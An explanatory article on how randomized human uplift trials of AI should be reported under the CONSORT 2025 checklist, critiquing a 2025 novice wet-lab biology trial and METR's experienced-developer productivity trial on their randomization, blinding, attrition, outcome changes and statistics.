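# Trial-Style Reporting for Randomized Experiments on AI Assistance and Uplift

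## What a trial report must state, and what an AI experiment adds

A human uplift study is an experiment, usually randomized, that measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers recruit participants, let chance decide who gets the system, set everyone the same kind of work and compare the results. The participants may be software developers, law students, schoolchildren, or novices attempting laboratory steps that a weapons-maker would also need. The name is slightly off, since the change can be zero or negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call it a misnomer but keep it, because people in AI policy already use it. (An RCT is a randomized controlled trial.)

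AI companies use these studies when deciding whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Employers and schools consult them before buying AI tools. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to evaluate their most capable models or publish safety evaluations. A human uplift study involves the people who would use an AI system, while many evaluations only compare AI systems with each other.

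The published accounts often lack detail. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers about 16 such studies, 15 of them randomized trials with at least two arms (groups to which researchers randomly assign participants). The smallest had fewer than 20 participants, the largest nearly 5,000, and the median was 110. Nine were public and four were under review; the researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for proprietary or security reasons. One interviewee complained that readers often cannot tell from model cards, the documents developers publish alongside a model, whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something at length.

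### Why the draw matters

Suppose a firm offers an AI assistant to whoever wants it and finds, six months later, that the people who took it work faster than everyone else. They may have been faster already because they were more experienced or more motivated, and statistical adjustment cannot remove a difference that nobody measured. In a randomized trial, chance decides who is offered the assistant. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains that this removes selection bias, including bias from traits that nobody recorded, and lets researchers use probability theory to calculate how large a gap chance alone would produce. The arms will still differ somewhat, and in a small trial perhaps a lot, but the confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) allows for differences due to chance.

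Randomization fails if someone can influence who gets which assignment. For example, a team leader who enrols staff one by one might see that the next slot is an AI slot and save it for her most eager colleague. The list of assignments would still be random, but the comparison would be biased. Allocation concealment prevents this by keeping the next assignment hidden from those who enrol participants. Even when the list is hidden, some assignments can be predictable. If researchers assign people in blocks of four, two to each arm, anyone who has seen the first three assignments in a block can work out the fourth.

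So a reader needs more than the sentence "we randomly assigned participants". Hopewell and colleagues note that some authors have used "random" to describe alternation or sorting by date of birth. They also cite studies of medical trials that found larger estimated effects where allocation concealment was inadequate or unclear.

### The checklist

A group of researchers and editors first published CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) in 1996 to address incomplete reports of medical trials. The current version, published in *CONSORT 2025 statement* by Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), has 30 items and a participant flow diagram, and 317 people took part in the survey that informed it. The paper opens with a line from the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". Most of the items concern randomized comparison and have little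 to do with medicine, so they also apply to experiments in offices and classrooms, although a software company has no duty to follow them.

Pre-registration is a public, dated record of the design and planned outcomes, made before the researchers see the data. Under item 2, authors give the registry, the number and the date. The date matters because a registration filed after the results came in cannot show what the researchers had planned. Under item 3, authors say where to find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, which fixes how they will analyse the data before they know the results. Plans can change for good reasons, and under item 10 authors report and explain any changes.

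Medical researchers have often failed to report changes to their primary outcomes. Hopewell and colleagues cite a comparison of 102 trials with their protocols, in which 62% of the reports had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. In a second set of 48 trials, the primary outcomes differed between protocol and report in 40%. None of the 150 reports mentioned a change.

The primary outcome is the one result, named in advance, on which the main conclusion rests. Item 14 requires authors to state the measurement, the form in which they use it for each participant, how they combine participants' values, and the time point. "Median minutes from opening the assigned task to an accepted solution, from the task log, within two weeks" meets this requirement, but "productivity" is too vague. A researcher who specifies only "productivity" can try several versions of it and publish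 the one that worked, and the more outcomes a researcher tests, the more likely it is that one will look significant by luck.

Unplanned analyses are legitimate if authors label them post hoc, meaning devised after seeing the data (items 21d and 28). Subgroup analyses cause the most trouble. A statistically significant benefit from AI among novices and a nonsignificant one among experts do not show that novices gain more, because the expert group may have been too small to detect a similar benefit. Researchers need an interaction test, which measures whether the effect differs between the two groups.

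Under item 16, authors explain how they chose the sample size: the difference they hoped to detect, the significance level, and the power, meaning the probability of detecting that difference if it exists. This matters most when a trial finds no effect, because a trial with forty participants may be able to rule out an enormous effect but not a smaller one that would still be useful. Authors also disclose any interim looks at the data, since each extra look at the usual 5% threshold raises the false-positive rate further above 5% unless they adjust for it.

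Item 12a covers eligibility, meaning who could take part. Authors should also report how they recruited participants. Researchers apply eligibility criteria before random assignment, so unusual criteria limit who the result applies to but leave the comparison between groups fair. For example, the results of a well-run trial on paid student volunteers may not apply to partners at a law firm.

Under item 13, authors describe the intervention and the comparator in enough detail for someone else to repeat the trial. In AI experiments, the comparator is the control condition, meaning what the comparison group may use, such as the internet without AI. An effect is a difference between arms, so it depends on the control condition as much as on the intervention. Authors nevertheless tend to neglect the comparator. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 214 paediatric trials in which the descriptions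 of standard care were less complete than those of the new treatment in the same trials.

Blinding means keeping participants, assessors or analysts unaware of who is in which arm. People confuse it with allocation concealment, which is always possible and ends at assignment. Blinding starts at assignment and is sometimes impossible. A participant using a chatbot knows she has one, so her results may partly reflect what she expects AI to do for her, which Paskov and colleagues discuss as an expectancy effect. The person grading her essay can still be unaware of her arm, and under item 20 authors state exactly who was unaware of what. The label "double blind" is too ambiguous for this purpose. In a survey covering 200 trials with that label, authors reported 18 different combinations of blinded groups.

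Harms are unwanted effects on participants or others. An adverse event is a single recorded unwanted occurrence, whether or not the AI caused it. Authors report how they looked for harms (item 15) and what they found in each arm (item 27). Asking every participant the same questions is a systematic search. If authors instead wait for complaints, a report of "no harms" is weak evidence of safety.

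### The flow diagram, with an invented trial

Item 22 is the flow diagram, a chart of boxes that each show a number of participants. *CONSORT 2025 Flow Diagram* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the template. In a hypothetical trial, people attempt a difficult task with or without an AI system, and the outcome is whether they complete it by the deadline.

The first box in the chart shows the number of people the researchers assessed for eligibility, say 240. A side box shows the 40 who did not enter the trial: 15 did not meet the criteria, 20 declined and 5 stayed out for other reasons. These counts matter only for judging how typical the participants are. The next box shows the 200 people the researchers randomized, and the chart then splits into two columns.

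| Stage | Box | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | Allocated to intervention | 100 | 100 |
| Allocation | Received allocated intervention | 100 | 100 |
| Allocation | Did not receive it (with reasons) | 0 | 0 |
| Follow-up | Lost to follow-up for primary outcome (with reasons) | 0 | 0 |
| Follow-up | Discontinued intervention (with reasons) | 20 | 0 |
| Analysis | Analysed for primary outcome | 80 | 100 |
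| Analysis | Excluded from analysis (with reasons) | 20 | 0 |

Suppose each arm has 100 people, and 30 in each complete the task. In the AI arm, 20 of the others get frustrated with the system and leave before the deadline. The researchers exclude them on the grounds that they did not really use the AI. The success rate in the AI arm is now 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, compared with 30% in the control arm, and the researchers can report a relative improvement of 25%.

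The success rate rose only because the denominator shrank from 100 to 80, since no more people succeeded. The control arm's 70 unsuccessful people all stay in the count, although some of them would presumably have quit if they had been assigned the AI system. Random assignment made the two original groups of 100 comparable. Excluding the 20 people who quit the AI system undoes that, because nobody in the control arm faced the same choice.

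An intention-to-treat analysis compares all participants in the groups they were randomized to, whether or not they used the AI or finished. Here it shows no difference, with 30 out of 100 in each group. A per-protocol analysis compares only those who followed the study's rules, which gives the 37.5%. It can be useful, but it needs extra assumptions about who drops out. Because authors use both labels loosely, Hopewell and colleagues prefer that they state who is in each analysis (item 21b).

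A bigger trial would make the spurious gain of 7.5 points more misleading. With 100 people per arm, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to 21, so a careful reader would not conclude that there was a gain. With 1,000 per arm, the interval runs from about 3 to 12, and the false result is statistically significant.

A reader with the diagram can see 80 participants beside 100 and find the missing 20 one box higher. If the authors also explain why those 20 are missing, the reader can redo the calculation in a minute. Without the diagram, the reader sees only two percentages and has no reason to suspect a problem. This invented case is easy to correct because those who left had plainly not succeeded. Attrition, the loss of participants or of their outcome data after randomization, is much harder to correct when nobody knows how those who left would have done.

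### A full report and a good trial

CONSORT is a guide to reporting, and Hopewell and colleagues insist that it is not an instrument for assessing quality. This is easy to forget when using it as a checklist. If a trial of 20 volunteers lost half the participants in one arm, and the researchers graded the work themselves knowing who had used AI, a report that disclosed all of this would be complete, but the trial would still be poor.

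Some medical researchers concealed the assignments properly but did not report it, as others found by reading the protocols. A missing item therefore leaves open whether the step was done, and should not count as a finding against the researchers. However, the studies that link inadequate concealment to exaggerated effects group "unclear" trials with inadequate ones, so a reader whose report omits concealment has some reason to trust the estimate less, and a better reason to look for the protocol.

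How much the checklist helps is uncertain. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials by Cochrane, the network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. It found that trial reports in journals that endorse CONSORT covered 25 of 27 items more completely than reports in other journals. The endorsing journals may already have been stricter, and Hopewell and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot prove that endorsement caused the difference. The comparison also covers only how completely trials were reported, not how well they were run.

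### What an AI experiment adds

Unlike a tablet, a hosted AI model may change during a trial, and its users vary far more in skill than people who swallow tablets. Items 13 and 24 already cover the intervention as planned and as delivered, but an author could satisfy their medical wording and still leave out details needed to interpret an AI result. The interviews by Paskov and colleagues point to five such details.

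- The exact model version and the dates of use. One interviewee found the same model refusing more requests after an update, with no way back to the earlier snapshot. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison can stay fair, but the effect belongs to a changing product. If it reaches some participants and not others, people in the same arm had different treatments.
- Settings and safeguards, meaning the developer's standing instructions to the model, the safety filters, and extras such as the ability to run code. In a study of misuse this can decide the matter. A null result with the filters on is evidence about the filtered product, and says little about the same model without them.
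- Training and earlier experience. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift in a complete novice, and possibly success from the same person after six months of practice. A study of beginners can answer how well people do with AI now. Safety decisions often turn on how well they will do in a few years, which is another question.
- Actual use. Access is not use, and system logs can show how many people opened the tool and how often. If 40 of 100 never touched it, the intention-to-treat result is the effect of offering AI. A manager who is pricing licences may want exactly that number, while someone asking what AI does for a committed user will find it too low or too high, depending on whether the tool helps or hinders.
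- The AI tools within reach of the control arm. Programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, the AI coding assistant from GitHub, so "without AI" needs a list of what was allowed and what the researchers blocked.

Even a good list does not show what the control arm did. Contamination is the use of AI by participants in the control arm. One interviewee expected much more of it than in drug trials, where people in the control group usually cannot get the drug. Participants can also pass on tricks they learned from the AI, which Paskov and colleagues call spillover. Both tend to reduce the difference between the arms. A small difference may then mean that AI helps little, or that the control arm also had some help from it, and only the authors can supply the evidence to distinguish these explanations.

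The interviewees suggested restricted laptops, monitoring, and an "amnesty" after the study in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty, so that the researchers can leave out their data. The amnesty is a good way to learn how much contamination there was. But leaving out the people who confess is an exclusion after randomization, like dropping the 20 who walked out of the invented trial. Authors who do this should report how many people they excluded from each arm and the result with those people included.

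## The 2025 wet-lab biology trial: a report written to the medical checklist

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) state in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that their trial satisfies the requirements of CONSORT 2025, so it is a natural first case to check against the list. They ran it at Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, to find out whether large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) help beginners with laboratory work that someone building a virus would also have to master. LLMs had already done worryingly well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay by Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But it was unclear how much of this skill a novice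 could put to use in the lab.

The researchers recruited 153 adults around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The participants came in for 39 four-hour sessions from 26 June to 22 August 2025. They worked alone, without a protocol or a teacher, on five tasks: accurate pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling DNA), production of a harmless virus, and RNA measurement. The middle three tasks formed the core sequence, and the primary outcome was whether a participant completed all three.

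The control arm had the internet, with forums read-only and with email, chat and all known AI tools blocked. The AI arm had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The classifiers are therefore unlikely to explain a poor result. Whether they were on also matters when reading the misuse trials that AI companies report. Neither arm could ask anyone for help, so the trial measures what AI adds for people with nobody to ask. It might add less for someone who can email a biologist.

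### An assignment nobody could steer

An independent statistician randomized all 153 people in a single batch, separately for the morning and afternoon sessions. Because everyone had already enrolled, nobody could reserve an upcoming assignment for a person they favoured. Batch randomization can still be manipulated through the seed, the starting number from which a computer program derives its random assignments. Whoever picks the seed could try many seeds and keep the list that puts the best-prepared people in the preferred arm.

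To prevent this, the researchers took the seed from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Randomness Beacon, a public source of timestamped random numbers. They registered the timestamps in advance and published the program, so an auditor with the list of participants could rerun the draw and check whether the assignments match. The statistician uploaded the resulting table directly into the study database, which hid the assignments from the staff. This is allocation concealment in the strict sense, and the paper describes it in enough detail for others to copy.

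Blinding was harder, since participants knew their own arm and the two arms worked in separate spaces. The researchers tried to keep the people who measured and analysed the results unaware of the assignments. Each participant handed in samples under a secret code. Two coordinators who knew the assignments acted as couriers but had no part in designing the study, assessing outcomes or analysing data. Samples from the two arms were mixed into batches before testing, so that nobody could infer a sample's arm from when it arrived.

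Instruments produced most of the measurements, leaving little room for generous grading. The precautions mattered more when people had to decide who counted as having followed the protocol, which statistical test to use, and where to set a threshold for success. The researchers made several of these decisions late, some after the last session. Someone who does not know which samples came from which arm cannot knowingly choose the option that favours one arm.

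Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that trained safety officers continuously oversaw the participants. An officer in a room of people typing questions to chatbots would soon realize which arm it was. Yet the paper lists only the two coordinators as unblinded and does not explain how the officers stayed unaware.

Blinding the investigators also does not control for participants' expectations. Between week 2 and week 8, people in the internet arm grew more convinced that LLMs would have helped them, while people in the LLM arm grew less convinced that LLMs helped them. Disappointment could have made people in the internet arm give up sooner, but the attendance records show little sign of this, since the two arms lost almost the same number of people.

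### Nine successes

Hong and colleagues assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the internet arm. In each arm, 64 met the per-protocol standard, which in practice meant attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions. A blinded committee of three decided who qualified. The other 25 people, 13 from the AI arm and 12 from the internet arm, left early or missed too many sessions. Unlike the invented trial above, which dropped its frustrated users, the main analysis keeps all 25 in their original arms, including two who withdrew within 48 hours without opening an AI tool.

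The researchers also used an exit survey to check for contamination in the internet arm. Of the 76 participants, 65 said they had never used AI during the study, two said they had used it once, two said occasionally, and seven didn't answer. When the researchers excluded the four who reported using AI, none of the conclusions changed. Even if all seven who didn't answer had used AI, the total would be 11 of 76, provided the others told the truth.

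The table combines Hong and colleagues' estimates for everyone randomized with Active Site's rounded task success rates. A risk ratio above 1 means people succeeded more often with AI.

| Outcome | AI arm | Internet arm | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | One-sided P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (primary outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
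| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

Four people in the AI arm and five in the internet arm completed the core sequence. The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference, and it is high (0.759) because the AI arm did slightly worse. Hong and colleagues pre-registered a one-sided test because they were looking for uplift. A two-sided test would also count extreme results in favour of the internet arm. Their choice is defensible in a study of risk, but a one-sided test cannot show that AI made novices perform worse, and a one-sided 5% threshold is about as easy to pass as a two-sided 10% threshold.

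The researchers had planned for many more successes. From pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would finish, and calculated that about 75 people per arm would give them 90% power to detect that gap. At the internet arm's actual success rate of 6.6%, they estimated about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, so the trial would have missed an effect of that size almost two times in three. The odds are the number who succeed divided by the number who fail, so an odds ratio of 2 here means that the success rate rises to about 12%. The trial would have missed a tripling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 17%, roughly one time in four.

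So the result is weak evidence that AI does not help novices, but much better evidence against the gain of 21.6 percentage points that the researchers assumed when they designed the trial. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. As a ratio, the interval runs from a fall of three quarters to a 2.6-fold rise, and it is this wide because the ratio compares only four people with five. Active Site concedes that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

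The pilot results also failed to predict where AI would help. They suggested a small gain in cell culture (from 53% to 58%) and a large one in molecular cloning (from 58.5% to 85.5%). In the trial, the AI arm had its largest advantage in cell culture and did slightly worse than the control arm in cloning. A plausible reason, based on the chat logs, is that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, whereas for cloning the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

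Others had also expected more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was 12% for the internet arm and 27% for the AI arm. Virologists were furthest from the results, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. Active Site did not approach the forecasters until August 2025, when the trial was already under way, but they answered without knowing the outcome. Their forecasts are useful as a record of what people expected, because readers of a null result can easily feel that they had expected it all along.

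Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which seems a fair response to nine successes. For a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, their median forecast of the AI arm's success rate was 7%, and the middle half of the forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. Four successes among the 77 people in the original AI arm are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%, so this trial alone cannot justify such close agreement, especially about models its participants never used.

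### Cell culture in two analyses

The choice of analysis set hardly matters for the primary outcome, since all nine people who succeeded also met the per-protocol standard, but it affects whether the cell culture result is statistically significant. Among everyone randomized, 53 of 77 people succeeded at cell culture with AI and 42 of 76 without it (P = 0.059). In the per-protocol analysis, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it (P = 0.025).

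The AI arm has 11 more successes in both analyses. Excluding the 25 people with poor attendance removes four successes, two from each arm, and 21 failures, so the gap widens from 13.6 to 17.2 percentage points only because the arms are smaller. Attrition was similar enough between the arms that the per-protocol figure is probably not badly biased. It estimates how much AI helps people who turn up nearly every day, which a reader may reasonably want to know.

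Hong and colleagues report both figures and label them clearly, but in their discussion they write without qualification that LLM access improved performance in cell culture. They did not adjust for testing four secondary outcomes because they considered each task to involve a distinct skill. The simplest adjustment would divide the 5% threshold by four and require a P value below 0.0125, and neither figure meets that threshold. A two-sided test would also double the per-protocol P value to about 0.05.

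An exploratory analysis of time provides a second piece of evidence that AI helped with cell culture. The AI arm succeeded about six days earlier on average (P = 0.02). This average counts people who never succeeded as taking until the end of the study, so part of the difference reflects the larger number of successes in the AI arm, and successful participants with AI were not necessarily six days faster than successful participants without it. AI probably helped with cell culture, but the main analysis of everyone randomized does not establish this at the trial's own threshold.

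### How much the pooled estimate can carry

Because there were so few successes on the harder tasks, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They disclose that they devised this analysis post hoc. The model allows for differences in participants' skill and in task difficulty. It also assumes that AI's effects on the five tasks are somewhat similar, so a noisy estimate for one task moves towards the average of the others.

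The model predicts that AI would increase the success rate 1.42-fold on a new, "typical" task of the same kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

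The odds are about six to one in favor of a modest benefit, which is far from having observed one. The abstract is too generous when it concludes that LLMs "were associated with a modest performance benefit", because the interval includes a fall of a quarter in the success rate. The statistical model may also understate the uncertainty. Five tasks are a small sample for estimating the effect on a typical task, and one of them was a pipetting warm-up that about four in five people passed in either arm. The tasks were also not independent. Participants chose where to spend their time, and they had to succeed in cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so one early advantage could affect two results. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate these influences for individual tasks, but the three other versions of the model they fit gave broadly similar pooled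 estimates.

The upper end of the interval may be the more useful number, since it indicates that an average gain of more than 2.6-fold on such tasks is unlikely. But this limit applies only to novices with four hours of training in AI use, working with mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues advise against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

Another exploratory analysis splits the four tasks after pipetting into 22 small steps. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of them. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, with no explanation for the different count.) The steps within a task are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth has already passed the first four, so a few persistent people can put their arm ahead at every step. The result also depends on which steps are chosen. For virus production, the researchers had pre-registered an intermediate milestone, which 13.0% reached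 with AI and 13.2% without. The list of steps replaces that milestone with an easier threshold, at which the AI arm was ahead. Getting further before failing could still matter, as the researchers argue, because someone with more than eight weeks might go on to finish, but the trial could not test this.

### What changed after the start

Hong and colleagues registered the trial on AsPredicted, a public registry, before the participants began. They registered the statistical analysis plan after the trial started but before unblinding, when the analysts learned who had been in which arm. In the first registration they specified a z-test, an approximation that becomes unreliable when successes are rare. In the later plan they replaced it with Fisher's exact test, and they explain in the paper that there were too few successes for the z-test.

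That explanation implies that someone already knew roughly how many people had succeeded overall when the plan became final. A plan written before the first session would be a stronger guarantee. Still, a researcher who knows that nine people succeeded, but not which nine, cannot tell which test would favour AI. The change made no practical difference, because no sensible test would find an effect with four successes in one group and five in the other.

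Changes to the success thresholds deserve more attention. On the second day, the researchers relaxed the pipetting standard that participants had to meet before moving on, because few were meeting it. They also let anyone who still hadn't met it after ten days move on. They lowered one requirement for the cloning milestone before anyone had submitted a sample. After the trial ended but before unblinding, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original. They explain that participants had received only small volumes of a key material, and that they based the new level on what their own staff could achieve.

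Virus production is one of the three core tasks, so this last change altered the primary outcome. The paper discloses the change, the reason and the timing, as item 10 requires, but it does not give the result under the original, stricter threshold. With only nine successes in total, readers need to know how many would still count under that threshold. The blinding protects against a threshold chosen to favour one arm, but it does not show how much the success rates of 5.2% and 6.6% depend on the new definition.

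The treatment also changed during the trial. All participants in the AI arm gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August, for the last 12 sessions, and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, for the last five. The paper gives these dates and the share of use for each company's models, though it often names a model series where an exact version would be better. It also shows that participants used the tools unevenly. Some barely used them, 40% never uploaded an image, and heavier users did no better at cell culture. The accounts of the safeguards differ slightly. Hong and colleagues write that the models had no safety classifiers enabled, while Parry and colleagues write that "some relevant models" had their safeguards removed.

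Freezing the set of models would have made the treatment more uniform, but the results would have applied to older models. In his essay for METR, Righetti counts four frontier models companies launched while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up, so nobody could repeat it for every release. He proposes a regular series of trials, perhaps two a year, alongside the quicker tests that companies run on each model, and wants transparent methods so that policymakers can interpret the results.

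### The claim to satisfy CONSORT 2025

The claim is too strong if taken literally, but it is well founded on assignment, blinding, sample size and the analysis of everyone randomized. The paper even states that participants had no part in designing the study, a CONSORT 2025 item that authors outside medicine could easily overlook.

Some of the gaps are small. Under CONSORT, the title should identify the study as a randomized trial, but this paper's title does not. The text doesn't include how many people applied or how many the researchers turned away. It also counts participants who left the study together with those who only missed sessions, and gives no reasons for either. The researchers published their analysis code, but the data availability section refers only to the registration appendix and the analysis plan, and the paper does not specify whether others can obtain the participants'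 data.

Participants filled in the "baseline" surveys at session 5, after several days in their arms, and took a reasoning test at the end of the study. Their assigned arm could not have affected answers about age, but it might have affected opinions of how useful chatbots are. The subgroup analyses, which found no clear differences, rely partly on these measurements. The paper also describes the arms as well balanced, although 12 people in the AI arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification and only three in the internet arm did. Chance can produce such an imbalance in a properly randomized trial, but if graduates learn laboratory work faster, it would have made AI look slightly more helpful.

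Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped pay for the trial by Hong and colleagues. Each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. The paper states that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, and it declares no competing interests. It does not discuss whether the board could have blocked an unwelcome result or only dangerous technical details. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models the participants used, are acknowledged for helping with design and operations. None of this suggests that anyone interfered, and a null result with the classifiers off would have been hard to obtain without the companies.

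The most serious omission concerns harms (items 15 and 27). Hong and colleagues describe their precautions, which included low-risk biological materials, safety training and approval by an ethics board. They do not report how they recorded accidents or whether any occurred. The 153 participants were beginners who spent up to 156 hours each in a working laboratory, and half of them had advice from models that often got the materials for one task wrong. The AI arm may have had more spills and injuries than the internet arm, or fewer, because a nervous novice could ask a model before touching something. Safety officers watched both arms for eight weeks, so the researchers were in an unusually good position to find out.

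## METR's software-developer trials: who agrees to work without AI

The Boston trial tested beginners, but METR, the nonprofit for which Righetti wrote his essay, has tested people who were already expert at their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had an average of five years' experience on their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. They completed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as bug fixes and new features, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

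Each developer listed tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, they had to avoid all generative AI, including language-model autocomplete, but could still use search engines. The outcome was the working time developers reported for each task, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for.

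On average, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Experts in economics and machine learning expected cuts of 39% and 38%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer; METR 2026). After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Even at the bottom of the interval, tasks took 2% longer, so the developers misjudged AI's effect by more than 20 percentage points. Surveys that ask developers how much faster AI makes them are therefore weak evidence.

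### Sixteen people, 246 tasks

If METR had given AI to eight developers and withheld it from the other eight, one unusually fast person could have swung the result. Randomizing tasks lets researchers compare each developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it, so differences in skill between developers matter much less. Tasks still vary a lot in size, and the forecasts help with that. Becker and colleagues estimated this equation:

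log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and the percentage change in time is e^β − 1. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the assignment could not have influenced the forecasts. They predicted that the AI-allowed tasks would take somewhat longer without AI than the other tasks (116 minutes on average, against 106). Comparing raw averages gives a 34% increase in time, against 19% after adjusting for the forecasts.

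The 246 tasks came from only 16 developers. One completed 28 tasks and another only two, and the four busiest completed 93 between them. Tasks by the same developer share that person's habits, codebase and skill with Cursor. Every task provides some evidence about whether AI slowed these 16 people down, but for judging whether it would slow other experienced developers down, the sample size is 16. METR found these developers through its own contacts and by approaching active contributors.

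The main confidence interval addresses the narrower question, because it treats the tasks as separate observations. Becker and colleagues defend this because they randomized individual tasks and did not sample developers at random. When they resampled whole developers, and then tasks within each developer, the interval became somewhat wider. The main interval starts at 2%, so even a small widening could make it include zero. Becker and colleagues estimate that AI slowed 12 of the 16 developers (75%).

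Results for particular kinds of developer are less reliable. In one figure, the group with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience contains only one developer. AI appears to reduce that developer's time by about 25%, which would suggest that practice helps. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and belonged in the group too. Becker and colleagues disclose in a footnote that adding this person's tasks moves the estimate to roughly zero.

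Randomizing tasks also works best if one task does not affect another. A developer might learn something from AI on Monday and use it in a no-AI task on Tuesday. Developers chose the order of their tasks after learning the assignments, so some may have done the no-AI tasks when they were less tired. METR heard no reports of this, but it could not observe the developers' whole working week.

### Counting developers and tasks

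A flow diagram for this design should count developers and tasks separately, because the trial can lose either. The paper has no such diagram, but its appendices contain many of the numbers it would need.

| Stage | Developers | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in the interest survey | 51 | Not applicable |
| Selected | About 20 | Number listed not given |
| Left early | "Several" | Not given |
| Excluded by METR | 3 | Not given |
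| Randomized | Exact number not given | At least 283 |
| Left unfinished | Not applicable | 13 (6 AI allowed, 7 AI disallowed) |
| Dropped on purpose | Not applicable | 24 (split by condition not given) |
| Analysed | 16 | 246 (136 AI allowed, 110 AI disallowed) |

Adding the 37 missing tasks to the 246 completed ones gives 283, so at least 13% of the randomized tasks are missing from the analysis. Developers dropped 11 of the 24 tasks because they were too hard. If most of those 11 were no-AI tasks, that condition is missing some of its slowest work and AI looks worse than it was, whereas if most were AI-allowed tasks, AI looks better than it was. Becker and colleagues reviewed the 24 tasks by hand, asked the developers about them, and concluded that the assigned conditions were not the reason they were missing. Reporting the number of missing tasks in each condition would have let readers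 judge this for themselves.

METR excluded three developers, two because their projects had paused and one for widespread cheating. Excluding the last makes this partly a per-protocol analysis. For the remaining developers, METR hired reviewers to watch screen recordings. The reviewers found AI use in three of 54 recordings of no-AI tasks, or about 6%. Developers prompted no AI model in about one in six of the 44 recordings of AI-allowed tasks. The reviewers started with the shorter recordings, so these rates may not hold for long tasks. Both kinds of departure from the assigned condition would usually shrink the difference between the conditions, so they are a poor explanation for a slowdown.

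Becker and colleagues also tested several of their choices. They randomized 25 early tasks by a different method, and leaving those out gives an increase of 20%. For tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the study, they filled in the average review time. Extreme assumptions about those times give increases of 14% and 23%. They print the developers' instructions and exit survey, and report how often each AI model appeared in the recordings. They also list conclusions the trial doesn't support, including that AI fails to speed up most developers. METR has published the data.

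The main text and methods appendices mention no pre-registration, statistical analysis plan or sample size calculation. METR did ask outside experts to predict the ratio of completion times, which suggests that time was the main outcome from the start, though a registration would be better evidence. The paper also compares the quality of the code when developers submitted it for review, but not how many faults people found later, where harm from hasty AI use might appear.

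### Expectations about AI

Developers always knew whether they could use AI, so the result may include an expectancy effect. A developer who expects AI to help may underreport how long tasks took with AI, or become discouraged when assigned a no-AI task. Another may work harder on a no-AI task to prove that AI is unnecessary. These biases run in different directions, so a reader cannot tell from the lack of blinding alone whether the estimate is too high or too low.

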